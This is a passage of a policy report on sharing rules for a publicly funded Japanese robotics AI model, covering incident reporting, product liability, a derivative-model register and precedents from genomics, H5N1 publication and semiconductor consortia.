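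The dispute also supports the case for release. Because both models' weights were public, outsiders could make the accusation, check it and correct it within days. With only hosted access, they would have had to question the model or trust the company's word. A domestic release would preserve only part of this benefit, because Japanese recipients could inspect Noetra's weights but Alibaba could not check whether they contained parts of Qwen.

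### Who has to report an incident

Investigators can trace an incident only if they hear about it. In the EU, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health or property, to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Reporting duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. When they do, providers will have to tell national authorities about serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. A company that uses such a system will have to inform the provider first. Robots will mostly fall under machinery law, which from January 2027 will require manufacturers to inform the authorities immediately if a machine that does not comply with the law endangers people.

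A recipient's internal use can easily fall outside these duties. A manufacturer that lightly fine-tunes a model to search manuals or plan maintenance is not the model's provider, and its system will usually not be high-risk. If the model produces dangerous advice for an engineer, the AI Act does not require the manufacturer to report it to anyone.

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of the largest models to monitor and respond to safety incidents and to send the ministry the results of their risk management. It does not impose a general duty to report each incident. A factory that only uses an AI product is normally a user under the act and does not have a developer's duties. Japan's AI Promotion Act does not impose a duty to report incidents either.

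Workplace safety law fills part of the gap. A Japanese employer must report an injury to the labour inspectors without delay if the worker is off for four days or more. In South Korea, an absence of three days or more requires a report within a month. But these reports concern the accident and the machine, so inspectors may never learn which AI model was involved. They also leave out near misses, which could reveal a flaw before anyone is hurt.

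NEDO could close this gap for Noetra's recipients through the licence. It could require them to report injuries and serious near misses, including those from internal use, to both NEDO and Noetra within, say, three days. Reports should include the hash of the model file, because a firm might overwrite the file with a newer version before investigators arrive.

### Who pays for the harm

Product-liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. The EU's revised directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer of the robot or from the maker of a defective component, such as the model. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is also liable.

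The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. The court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. If several firms are liable, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them, and the firms must then divide the cost among themselves. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity, but a robot maker that builds it into a product remains liable.

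Under Japan's product liability law, the victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The law does not cover software supplied on its own, so a claim against Noetra would generally have to rest on negligence or a contract.

South Korean courts can presume a defect if the victim shows that the product was in normal use, that the cause was under the manufacturer's exclusive control, and that such harm does not normally happen without a defect. If a factory has fine-tuned its robot's model, it becomes hard for the victim to show that the manufacturer had exclusive control.

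All three systems normally allow claims for up to ten years after the product was supplied. Firms that alter a model therefore need to keep each version and its test results for at least that long.

### A robot accident, with and without a register

Suppose a Japanese software company receives Noetra's model and fine-tunes it to grip objects. A robot maker trains that version further for its own arm and compresses it to fit the on-board computer. A car-parts factory then fine-tunes the robot maker's version on pictures of its own parts, producing a third-generation derivative of Noetra's model. Later, the arm closes on the gloved hand of a worker who is clearing a jam.

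The worker's basic compensation does not depend on tracing the model, because Japan's state accident insurance pays regardless of who was at fault. Tracing affects who ultimately bears the cost and whether other robots with the same flaw stay in use.

With a register of derivatives, the investigation could go as follows:

1. Investigators compute the hash of the file on the robot and find its entry in the register.
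2. The entry names the version it came from. They follow these links back through the robot maker and the software company to Noetra, and obtain the copies that each firm has kept.
3. They run all four versions on the robot's camera recording. Noetra's original and the software company's version recognise the hand, but the robot maker's version and the factory's do not. The fault therefore probably entered at the robot maker, through either fine-tuning or compression.
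4. The register shows that 30 other factories have derivatives of the robot maker's version. NEDO can warn them the same day.

The robot maker now appears responsible, but the register alone is not enough to establish that. The employer may also have to pay if the factory had disconnected the sensor that should have stopped the arm. Investigators would need maintenance records and witnesses to determine whether it had.

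Without a register, investigators would have nothing to match the hash against. Comparing the weights would probably still show that the model descends from Noetra's, but not who made the versions in between. Purchase records would help, since the factory knows who sold it the robot and the robot maker knows where it got its model. However, investigators would have to go from firm to firm, and could get stuck if one had closed or deleted its old version.

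Statistical tests are a poor substitute for those records. If errors were independent, Ogawa and colleagues' method would get all three links right in about 41% of cases (0.74^3) with the training examples and about 17% without them. It also could not reconstruct the chain if a version was missing.

Even if the investigators identified the robot maker's version as the source, they would not have a list of the other factories that had altered it. The robot maker could contact its direct customers, but some might have resold their robots or passed on their altered versions. Finding those robots and versions could take weeks, and the arms would keep running in the meantime.

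A register depends on honest entries, and firms may forget to update it. NEDO could check it by comparing the weights of a random sample of registered models with those of their stated parents, which is a very good way to detect whether two models are related. The comparisons cannot show which model was derived from the other, but the register would record this. Storing the weights would cost little, because even at 60 GB per version, 1,000 derivatives would take up 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives.

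## Sharing rules in publicly funded biotechnology

Public funders of biology have long had to decide who gets the results. The Human Genome Project published its data within a day of producing it. US universities can keep patents on inventions they make with federal money, but the government can make them license those patents to others. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, gives sensitive genetic data only to researchers it has approved. This policy is the closest working precedent for a domestic release of model weights.

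### Daily release of the human genome

The Human Genome Project was an international public effort to read the full sequence of human DNA. In February 1996 its leaders met in Bermuda and agreed to put the sequence in the public domain as they produced it. Earlier guidelines had allowed laboratories six months to release their data. In April 1997 NHGRI, the US government's genome institute, applied the agreement, known as the Bermuda Principles, to its grants, calling on large sequencing centres to release every assembled stretch of at least 2,000 DNA letters within 24 hours. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the idea to biologists who studied the worm *C. elegans* and had tested ways of sharing data in earlier large projects.

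Daily release stopped any centre from withholding data to get a head start. It also made the sequence harder to patent, since nobody can patent what is already public.

The policy applied to assembled sequence, which soon left a gap. Centres using a newer method, whole-genome shotgun sequencing, read random fragments from the entire genome and typically assembled them only late in a project, so they could have followed the policy while publishing very little for years. A release condition that applies only to a "finished" model has the same weakness, because the developer can always keep training. METI's target of one model every fiscal year is better in this respect.

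The 24-hour deadline would not suit model weights. A centre that published a faulty stretch of sequence could correct it the next day, and the error was unlikely to hurt anyone in between. Noetra would need weeks or months between training and release to test altered copies of its model, and it could not take the weights back afterwards.

### What Celera's restrictions cost

A private company, Celera, sequenced the genome at the same time and sold access to its data. It protected the data mainly by contract. Academics could use it for free, but companies had to negotiate a licence for commercial use, and nobody could pass the data on. The restrictions on a gene lasted until the public project sequenced it too, which took up to two years.

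*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013) used this accident of timing to measure how the restrictions affected later work. It compared Celera's genes with genes that were public from the start, and also followed Celera's genes as they entered the public domain. It counted later research on each gene's links to disease and other traits, as well as diagnostic tests based on the gene. Celera's restrictions reduced this follow-on work by about 20 to 30%. The gap persisted after the restrictions ended, perhaps because researchers had already built up knowledge about other genes and kept working on those.

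Celera's genes may have been less promising to begin with, and following the same gene over time only partly addresses that problem. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in rejected ones, and found that patents had no sizeable effect on later research. This differs from the Celera result, possibly because a patent makes the invention public, whereas Celera controlled access to the data.

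Weights that a developer keeps to itself are more like Celera's data than like a patented gene. The study therefore gives some support to requiring release, particularly since follow-on work fell even though academics could use the data for free. But the 20 to 30% figure shouldn't be applied to AI models, because a firm that is refused one model can often download another, while someone who studies a disease gene cannot switch to a different gene.

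### The Bayh-Dole Act and march-in rights

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities, small businesses and nonprofits keep the patents on inventions they make with federal money. The government gets a free licence to use each invention for its own purposes. It also keeps "march-in" rights, which let the funding agency force the owner to license the invention to someone else.

An agency can do this on any of four grounds:

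- the owner is not taking effective steps to put the invention to practical use;
- the owner is not meeting a health or safety need;
- the owner is not meeting a requirement for public use that federal regulations set;
- the owner or its licensee has broken the act's rules on manufacturing in the United States.

The agency first notifies the owner and considers the owner's response, holding a hearing if they disagree about the facts. If a ground applies, the agency can order the owner to license a suitable applicant on reasonable terms, and can grant the licence itself if the owner refuses. The owner can appeal to the Court of Federal Claims. For the first and third grounds, the order has no effect until the appeals are over.

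No agency has used march-in rights in more than 40 years, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend. Patients and campaigners have asked NIH to use them several times, mostly because of high drug prices. In 2023 NIH refused a petition on the prostate cancer drug Xtandi after about sixteen months, reasoning that the drug was already widely available. Later that year the Biden administration published draft guidance that would allow agencies to march in if a product's price was not "reasonable". The Trump administration had not rescinded the draft when AIP, a federation of physics societies, reported on the act after August 2025.

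That month the Commerce Department began an action against Harvard. According to MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*, the department's letter set out plans to license Harvard's patents to third parties, which is march-in, and to take ownership of inventions that Harvard had not reported or claimed on time. Higher Ed Dive reports that the patents could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A completed march-in would be the first. The action also shows a risk in giving the state such a power, because it came during a much wider dispute between the administration and the university. A developer that fears political use of a march-in clause may not want the subsidy.

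March-in would work badly for weights even if agencies used it readily. A patent explains how to make the invention, so a competent company needs little more than permission, whereas a company with permission to use weights still needs a copy of the file. A funder that wants a similar power therefore has to require the developer to deposit a copy in advance with the agency or a trusted third party. The act also covers only patentable inventions, and weights probably don't qualify.

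March-in is also slow. Open models trail closed ones by three to eight months, so after sixteen months a march-in order might release a model that nobody wants any more. And march-in can only widen access, so an agency can't use it to stop an owner from releasing something dangerous.

NEDO avoided most of this by setting aside Japan's similar rule and taking ownership itself. A deposit would still be useful, because NEDO's special terms do not clearly entitle it to a copy of the weights.

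### How NIH shares human genomes

Open release suited the reference genome, but not the DNA and medical records of individual patients. Removing names doesn't fully solve the problem, because a genome can sometimes be matched to a person. NIH therefore keeps most such data in controlled-access repositories. Its user agreement, which NIH updated in January 2025, sets out a procedure that a funder could largely copy for weights:

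1. **Application.** A senior researcher describes the project in a paragraph or two and names the people who will use the data, including an IT director. An official who can legally bind the institution signs the request. Partners at other institutions have to apply separately.
2. **Committee review.** A committee checks whether the project fits what the patients agreed to and whether it could harm them or groups they belong to.
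3. **Permitted use.** Approval lasts one year and covers only the project described. Users may not try to identify anyone, sell the data or pass it to people whom NIH hasn't approved. NIH publishes the researcher's name and a summary of the project.
4. **Security.** Users have to protect the data and anything derived from it. Since 25 January 2025 they have had to meet NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard for sensitive information outside government systems, as the University of Delaware's *Important Update to NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025) explains.
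5. **Reports and sanctions.** Users must report a breach within 24 hours and send a detailed account within three business days. NIH can cut them off from all its controlled genomic data immediately.
6. **Renewal or destruction.** After a year, users report what they did and either apply to renew or destroy their copies. They may keep an encrypted minimum so that others can check their published results.

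The system handled about 47,200 requests in fiscal 2023, and the committees approved around 78% of them, according to *Human Genomic Data* (2025), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, GAO. NEDO would have a few hundred recipients at most in the early years, so the paperwork should not be an obstacle.

The yearly expiry is especially useful because recipients have to account for themselves to renew their licences. With a permanent licence, the funder has a reason to check on a recipient only when something goes wrong.

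A researcher who uses NIH data can destroy it after publishing a finding or developing a drug from that finding, but a robot maker that receives Noetra's model needs to keep its derivative and sell it inside machines that may run for ten years. NEDO could make the right to train new derivatives expire each year but let firms keep using versions that have already passed their tests.

### Whether users keep to the terms

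NIH has recorded few violations. By July 2018 it had approved 42,292 requests and dealt with 38 violations, about 0.1%, according to its *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations*. GAO lists 40 confirmed violations between then and May 2024. Ten were failures to cite the database in a publication, which GAO did not regard as a security matter. Seven were security breaches such as a compromised server, seven were research outside the approved project, and in three cases unapproved people gained access. NIH imposed penalties in eight of the 40 cases and was still investigating nine in September 2024. It often did not penalise researchers who reported a mistake themselves and fixed it quickly.

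These are only the violations that NIH heard about through users' annual reports, users' own admissions or whistleblowers. GAO found that NIH did not proactively check whether users encrypted the data or restricted access to their servers, so a careless institution could have gone unnoticed for years. The 0.1% rate also does not measure the yearly chance that a recipient loses Noetra's weights, because many violations were not leaks and one institution can make dozens of requests.

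Sharing data can go wrong even when the recipients are approved. In April 2026, UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data on half a million volunteers, discovered that someone had listed participants' data for sale on a Chinese shopping site. The data had gone to researchers at three approved academic institutions. Alibaba, which owns the site, removed the listings, and UK Biobank was told that nobody had bought the data. The charity suspended the institutions and the individuals involved.

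UK Biobank requires researchers to work on its own cloud platform, but some had downloaded data in the past. Moran (2026) reported in *UK Biobank seeks to recall downloads after health data breach* that the charity set out in June to recall those copies and seek assurances that researchers had deleted them from local servers. It has to rely on assurances because it cannot search every university's backups. Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, reported in November that UK Biobank would reopen access in phases, with closer checks on researchers and institutions and more active monitoring. Inoue (2026) sensibly concludes in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures* that oversight has to continue after approval, and that logs achieve little unless an institution is answerable for what happens to the data.

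Keeping the data on the funder's computers helps, though it is not foolproof. All of Us, an NIH programme with data on hundreds of thousands of Americans, requires researchers to analyse the data on a cloud platform. The platform raises an alert if someone moves a large amount of data, and the programme conducts random audits. GAO contrasts this with other NIH repositories, which let users download data. But according to DHInsights, federal inspectors later started a forbidden download by ticking a box confirming they understood the policy. The platform could not automatically tell harmless results from individual patients' records.

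Weights are easier to protect in this way because a host knows exactly which files contain them, and a customer who only wants the model's answers never needs to download any similar files.

### Users in countries of concern

NIH used to judge foreign requests for controlled-access data by the same criteria as American ones. In fiscal 2023, about 7% of requests (about 3,300) came from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, almost all from China. The review committees approved these at about the same rate as the rest. In April 2024, after a few applications raised doubts about who was really applying, NIH told the committees to reject new requests from those countries. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) went further and barred institutions in those countries from its controlled-access repositories, starting on 4 April 2025.

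NIH officials said that none of the 40 violations involved the six countries. The ban is therefore a precaution against foreign governments, not a response to known misuse by them. The precaution may be reasonable, since a state that copied the data would not report itself, but the compliance record does not show whether it is.

Eligibility under the notice depends on where an institution is located, so a similar test would admit Kuka's Japanese subsidiary. NIH's approach is also much more open than a domestic release, because researchers in most foreign countries can still apply. Japan could likewise let vetted firms in allied countries apply for Noetra's weights, although that would weaken the industrial case for the programme.

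### Models trained on controlled data

A generative model can memorise parts of its training data, so someone with the weights might be able to extract a patient's genetic information. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) therefore treats a model trained on controlled-access genomes, including its weights, as derived data. Approved users may train such a model if NIH has approved that use. They may share it only with collaborators who also have approval, and must delete it when the project closes, but they can renew the project to keep the model longer.

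This is the opposite of a release condition. If a government paid a university to train a model on these genomes and required it to publish the weights, the university could not meet both sets of terms. A funder should therefore check the terms on the training data before promising that the weights will be released.

NIH intended the rule to last until it could give fuller guidance, and in May 2025 it asked researchers how to share such models without leaking data. A broader draft policy from NIH (2025), open for comment until March 2026, would set minimum standards for any repository that shares sensitive human data from NIH-supported research. The repository would have to review requests before granting access, verify requesters' identities, restrict sharing with the six countries and meet a security standard. NIH would not count a site as controlled-access if it only asked users to register.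 By that measure, a download page where Japanese firms enter a company name and accept a licence would not be a controlled release.

Noetra faces the same problem with commercial data, since it wants manufacturers to contribute data from their factories. If its model memorises one company's production settings, a competitor with the weights could try to extract those settings, with no host to notice thousands of suspicious requests. NIH lets institutions limit how the data they submit is used, in line with what patients agreed to. Noetra could offer manufacturers similar limits and test each model for memorised data before release.

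### The H5N1 papers

NIH's procedure relies on approved users being able to do useful work while others have no access. In 2011 the US government faced a case where people around the world might need the information, and misuse could have killed millions.

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections by the time two NIH-funded teams experimented with H5 viruses. The teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Both teams wanted to publish their results, which could help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses but might also help someone make a pandemic strain.

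In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the methods and mutations that would let others repeat the work. Officials would give the full versions to people with a legitimate need for them. Flu researchers announced a pause in such experiments the following month.

The compromise failed largely because nobody had a system for sharing the full versions. Someone would have had to decide which laboratories in which countries qualified, and then stop them from passing the papers on. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 doubted that anyone could set this up quickly, given the different national laws, and favoured full publication after a delay. In March the advisory board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its mind, backing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and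 Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his paper to the journal. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

Full publication may still have been unsafe. A third of the voting members still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper as it stood, and an attack would be so rare that the absence of a known one since then is weak evidence of safety. The case also shows that restricted sharing is hard to improvise. By the time the board met, the experiments were complete, reviewers had read the papers and Fouchier had described his results at a conference. NEDO has more time, but it would need its list of recipients, licence and security checks in place before Noetra finishes a model that is too risky for general release.

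Funders can also act earlier, by refusing to support the research at all. Under a May 2025 executive order, NIH said it would end its support for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful, in countries of concern and in other foreign countries without adequate oversight. Stopping an experiment avoids the argument about whether to publish it, but also loses whatever it would have taught. The equivalent for an AI model is filtering its training text.

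### How weights compare

| | Controlled genomes | H5N1 papers | Weights held by recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can access be withdrawn? | On a hosted platform, yes; for downloads, only if users comply | No | Only if recipients comply |
| Is laboratory skill still needed? | Not to expose someone's data | Yes, a great deal | No, though misuse of a robot model may require a robot |
| Who is harmed by misuse? | Mainly the people who gave data, and their relatives | Potentially anyone | Workers, bystanders and other outsiders; firms that gave data |
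| Can use be audited? | Well on a hosted platform, poorly after download | No | Only with the recipient's logs or an inspection |

Weights have one advantage over genomic data when a release has to be withdrawn, because a leaked model loses commercial value as better ones appear, while a person's genome stays sensitive for their lifetime and their children's. A recall that takes a year may be too slow to protect Noetra's lead over foreign competitors, but that lead might not have lasted much longer anyway.

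Weights call for more caution than a published method mainly because they take less skill to use. Even with the H5N1 papers in hand, a person would need a specialised laboratory, the right viruses and years of training, whereas weights are a finished product. Robotics models retain some of this barrier, since a model that controls an industrial arm is of little use without the arm, but its knowledge of chemistry or software could still be used without one.

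NIH's committees compare a project with what patients agreed to. A worker who might be struck by a robot has made no such agreement, so a committee reviewing the release of model weights would need its own list of unacceptable uses and some expertise in machine safety. It would also have to consider harm to people outside the funding country, who have no say in a domestic release.

Auditing is likely to be harder for weights than for genomes. NIH's committees use academics' publications to check whether a project stayed within its limits, but manufacturers do not publish how they tune their robots. NEDO would therefore need to inspect some recipients in person, which NIH did not do routinely. If 200 firms held the weights, visiting a random tenth each year would mean 20 inspections, a modest cost for a programme with a yearly budget in the billions of dollars.

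## Sharing rules in semiconductor consortia

NIH shares data mainly with researchers, whereas NEDO wants to help companies that compete with each other. Governments have more experience of this in the chip industry, where they have funded research consortia of rival firms. The members had to agree on what to share, with whom and how soon. These are also the main questions for a release condition.

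### Japan's VLSI project

In 1976 Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba began a four-year joint project to match IBM's next generation of computers. They needed very large-scale integrated circuits (VLSI), chips with many more components than existing ones. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), METI's predecessor, paid part of the cost. METI puts the total at about ¥73 billion, of which the government paid ¥29 billion, or 40%. Other accounts put the government's share at 50% or 60%.

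About 100 researchers from the five companies and a national laboratory worked together in a building on NEC's premises. Their director, Yasuo Tarui, chose problems that were fundamental and common to all the companies, such as how to print finer patterns on silicon, and left out design work close to a product, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*. But most of the project's research took place in the companies' own laboratories, according to the National Academies' *"Hybrid" Organizations*. The companies therefore shared less than the project's reputation suggests.

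The companies had to repay the government only if they profited from the results. *Research Collaboration in Japan* (Samuels, 1987) reports that, under the general patent rules at the time, firms owned what they invented with such conditional loans. If the state commissioned the research outright, it owned the results and usually licensed them to any firm on equal terms. NEDO's ownership of the rights to Noetra's model follows the rule for commissioned research, which suits wide release much better than the rule for loans.

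*VLSI Revisited* (Sigurdson, 2004) reports that Canon and Nikon sold equipment and services to the VLSI project but had no access to its results, because MITI's research associations did not want non-members to make "unjustified gains". Sigurdson suggests that this may have created a lasting barrier between Japan's chipmakers and its equipment makers. NEDO could make a similar mistake if it gave Noetra's weights to robot makers but not to the software firms that build tools for them.

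Japan's share of the world chip market rose from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988. The project probably helped, but the companies were also investing heavily with income from their other businesses. Some company insiders, however, said that only the equipment makers benefited from the project. It had also pursued electron beams for drawing circuits, which chipmakers did not need in the 1980s because the older optical method kept improving.

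American trade officials repeatedly attacked the project as unfair support for private companies. In a memoir published by the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, a participant regrets that he did not get permission to describe it to American engineers, and that nobody showed American reporters around the cramped laboratory. He believes pressure from the US, or fear of it, kept MITI from starting another project on chip devices for 16 years. A domestic release of a subsidised model could provoke similar complaints, even if legal.

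*Semiconductor Consortia in Japan* (Fujimura, 2009) reports that Japan launched a series of consortia modelled on the VLSI project when the chip industry slumped in the 1990s. Since 2020, METI's guidelines for publicly commissioned research have normally required a foreign company to share ownership of its results with the Japanese state, which holds at least half.

### SEMATECH

Fourteen US chipmakers founded SEMATECH in 1987 to improve their manufacturing, in response to the VLSI project. The Defense Department paid nearly half of SEMATECH's annual budget of about $200 million. SEMATECH did not make or sell chips. About 220 of its 400 technical staff in Austin, Texas, were on loan from member companies for six months to two and a half years.

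Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, describe the original terms:

- Only US-owned chipmakers could join.
- Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year.
- Members had exclusive use of SEMATECH's knowledge for two years. Other US firms could then license it for a nominal royalty.
- Equipment makers that developed a product with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year.

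SEMATECH applied the ownership rule strictly. In 1988 it turned away a Japanese company with operations in the United States. Irwin and Klenow identify the company as Hitachi, while *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) names NEC. But members could still form joint ventures with foreign companies, and equipment makers could sell abroad, so some of the benefits reached foreign firms.

The fees were hard on small companies. A firm with chip sales of $20 million would have had to pay 5% of that amount, while one with sales of $5 billion paid 0.3%. Small firms also complained that they could not spare their best engineers for a year in Austin. Requiring subsidised developers to release their model weights would at least avoid the fee.

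The restrictions on results did not last. Non-members and equipment makers objected strongly to the one-year ban on sales, and SEMATECH suspended it in late 1991. Members kept the right to buy new equipment first, which gave them a lead of six to nine months. SEMATECH also dropped the two-year exclusive licence. It began working with foreign companies on larger silicon wafers in 1995, and government funding ended in fiscal 1996. By the early 2000s, five of its 13 corporate members were foreign.

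NEDO may come under similar pressure, since Japanese firms that build products on Noetra's model will want to sell them everywhere. NEDO can widen a domestic release later if the restrictions prove too burdensome, but it cannot restrict an open release to Japan afterwards.

### SEMATECH's effect on research spending

Irwin and Klenow tested two explanations of what SEMATECH did for its members. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, it got members to fund research that would also benefit their rivals and that each firm would otherwise have left to others, so their total research spending would rise. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, it kept members from duplicating each other's research, so their total spending would fall.

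The economists collected financial data for 1970–1993 on 71 US firms listed as semiconductor companies, including six of SEMATECH's 14 founding members. They compared members' research spending as a share of sales with that of non-members, before and after SEMATECH began. They adjusted for lasting differences between firms, industry-wide changes from year to year, and each firm's age and previous research spending.

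Membership lowered research spending as a share of sales by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points in the main estimates. If 1.4 points is typical, the members, whose 1991 sales were $20.7 billion, spent about $300 million a year less on research, equal to 9% of the research spending of all the firms in the sample.

A simplified version of their model shows how a fairly small consortium could save so much. Suppose 14 equal members each pay in 1% of their sales and the government doubles the money. The consortium then has a budget equal to 28% of one member's sales. If a dollar of its research is worth *θ* dollars of a member's own, each member can cut its own research by 28*θ*% of sales and know just as much as before. Since it has paid in 1%, its total spending falls by:

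28*θ* − 1 (in percentage points of sales)

A fall of 1.4 points implies a *θ* of about 0.09. Each dollar of joint research therefore replaced about nine cents of research at each member, or about $1.20 across all 14. With enough recipients, sharing can be worthwhile even if each finds the result only slightly useful.

Irwin and Klenow concluded that their results fitted the sharing hypothesis better, and that sharing did not justify a subsidy because firms had every reason to pay for it themselves. They could not tell whether SEMATECH had made its members more productive.

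Flamm and Wang found serious problems with the study. Twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making semiconductors. Two sets of results were swapped in the published article. When Flamm and Wang ran the original data and code, they could not reproduce many of the figures. One estimate, published as a fall of about one percentage point, came out as a hundredth of that.

They then removed unsuitable firms, added others and extended the data to 1998. Most of their estimates still pointed to lower spending by members, but the margins of error were very large and the results changed with the choice of firms and method. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat. The $300 million figure is therefore at best a rough indication.

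They also disputed the conclusion about subsidies. Pooling the early stages of research can lead firms to do more research overall by making further projects worthwhile. Suppose two companies each need $60 million of preliminary work before they can spend $50 million on a product that will earn $100 million. Neither would go ahead alone, because the total cost is $110 million. If they split the preliminary work, each pays $80 million in total and both products make a profit. A shared base model could have this effect on robot makers that cannot afford to train their own.

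The best evidence that SEMATECH was useful to its members is that they kept paying after the subsidy ended, and paid more than before. Noetra's funder could use a similar test by asking recipients to pay a fee after a few years. If few were willing, the weights would probably not be worth much to them. SEMATECH's fees excluded small firms, so this fee would have to be low enough for them to afford.

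### Imec's layers of rights

Imec, a research centre in Leuven, Belgium, had over 600 industry partners in 2021, and a company can join one programme without committing to the others, according to The Republic of Agora (2024). Partners can share early research with each other or use imec's production lines for private work.

Imec licenses its existing knowledge to each partner in its main industrial programmes. It co-owns results that a partner's visiting researchers help to produce, and can share them with the other partners. Work that a partner commissions for its own products stays private, so a chipmaker can use the common research without revealing its own applications to rivals.

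A similar division would work for Noetra's model. The base model would belong to the common layer, and each manufacturer's factory data and derivative model would be private. Noetra might want recipients to share improvements back, such as a better way of recognising hands near a machine. The licence should state which layer these improvements belong to before anyone starts work. Partners in Japan's current research programme on AI chips for small devices are already expected to agree on intellectual property before they sign their contracts, with METI's guidelines as a reference.

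Imec has a separate programme, icon, for smaller projects with companies, which have to pay at least half the cost. Imec's *FAQ about intellectual property rights (IPR)* explains that a company can access results from any part of a project to which it contributed, if it needs them to use its own results. For software, it normally gets only the object code, which a computer can run but people cannot easily read or change. To get the source code, it has to show that the object code isn't enough.

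Weights fall somewhere between the two. Like object code, they can be run without revealing how the developer made them. But a recipient can alter them fairly easily by fine-tuning, so imec's default offers more control than handing over weights does.

### The US CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for chip factories in the United States and $11 billion for research. Its conditions on factory subsidies concern money and security more than sharing. For ten years after an award, a recipient may not significantly expand chip production in China or other countries of concern, with some exceptions for older types of chip. It also may not do joint research with certain foreign entities, or license technology to them, if the technology raises security concerns. The Commerce Department can take back the whole award if a company breaks these rules.

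Companies that received more than $150 million also had to agree that if a project earned more than forecast by an agreed margin, they would pay the government part of the excess, up to 75% of the award. None of these conditions required a company to give its manufacturing methods to competitors. The government wanted factories in the United States, and it could get them without making the technology more widely available.

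The government has since given up some of these rights. In August 2025 it agreed to convert $8.9 billion of support for Intel into shares, giving it about 10% of the company. As part of the deal, it dropped the profit-sharing and recovery terms on $2.2 billion it had already paid. A state can likewise waive a developer's duty to release weights, or stop enforcing recipients' duties to protect them. Publishing the terms and any changes to them would at least make this visible.

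The research money was closer in purpose to SEMATECH. It was meant to fund a National Semiconductor Technology Center, where companies and universities could work together and build prototypes. The Commerce Department chose a new nonprofit, Natcast, to run the centre. In August 2025 the department took back up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, arguing that the previous administration had set up the nonprofit unlawfully. Members that had planned to use the centre's facilities could no longer count on Natcast to provide them.

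Firms with their own copies of a model would keep access if a state-funded host lost its budget after an election. But their copies would gradually become outdated, and there might be nobody left to send them safety fixes.

### Sharing duties in the EU

EU law restricts subsidies to companies, but the European Commission can approve them for an "important project of common European interest". The project's benefits must reach beyond the companies that get the money. In June 2023 the Commission approved up to €8.1 billion from 14 countries for a microelectronics project involving 56 companies.

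The companies have to share results with European researchers and firms outside the project. They typically promise to publish or present unpatented findings, to license patented ones on fair and non-discriminatory terms, and sometimes to let outsiders use test facilities. If a project makes much more money than expected, the company has to return part of the subsidy.

These duties cover research and the first industrial use of a new process, and the subsidy cannot pay for mass production. A company can meet some of the duties with conference talks, which may be of little practical use to a small manufacturer. Still, licensing on fair terms is a working precedent for a funder that wants broad access to a model without releasing its weights publicly. Licensing also gives the owner a record of who is using the technology.

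### How well the comparison holds

Semiconductor consortia shared both early-stage research and work closer to practical use. The VLSI laboratory shared mostly early-stage research, and Interreg Europe notes that imec's icon projects end with a demonstration rather than a product ready for sale. But about 80% of SEMATECH's research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*.

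A bigger difference is that even a finished manufacturing process is of little use without a plant, which now costs billions of dollars, and engineers who know how to run it. Several executives from SEMATECH's member companies said its technology spread most easily when people worked together in person. A rival that stole SEMATECH's documents would still have needed much of that equipment and experience.

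Using model weights takes far less equipment and experience than using a chip process or the H5N1 papers. Semiconductor consortia could therefore concentrate on commercial leaks, while a funder that releases weights also has to consider misuse by people without a factory.

The economics are more similar. SEMATECH's members shared better manufacturing methods and competed by selling their own chips. Robot makers could similarly share a base model while selling competing robots. But Noetra's product is the model itself, so it resembles an equipment maker that has to give its machine away. It would need another source of income once the subsidy ends.

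SEMATECH's original two-year delay would also be too long for model weights. Open models trail closed ones by only three to eight months, so most weights would be obsolete before outsiders received them. Even SEMATECH's later lead of six to nine months would use up most or all of that gap. A delay for weights should last only as long as it takes to test and repair the model.

Samuels found that leading Japanese firms often stayed out of joint research in fields where they were ahead. Hitachi, for example, refused to join a government laser project because it thought it was well ahead of its competitors. A strong AI developer might refuse a subsidy with a release condition for the same reason, leaving the funder with weaker applicants.

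### What early-stage sharing would mean for AI

A funder could require AI developers to share the kind of knowledge that chip consortia shared, while letting them keep their weights private. GENIAC's 2026 rules already move in this direction by requiring winners to share know-how.

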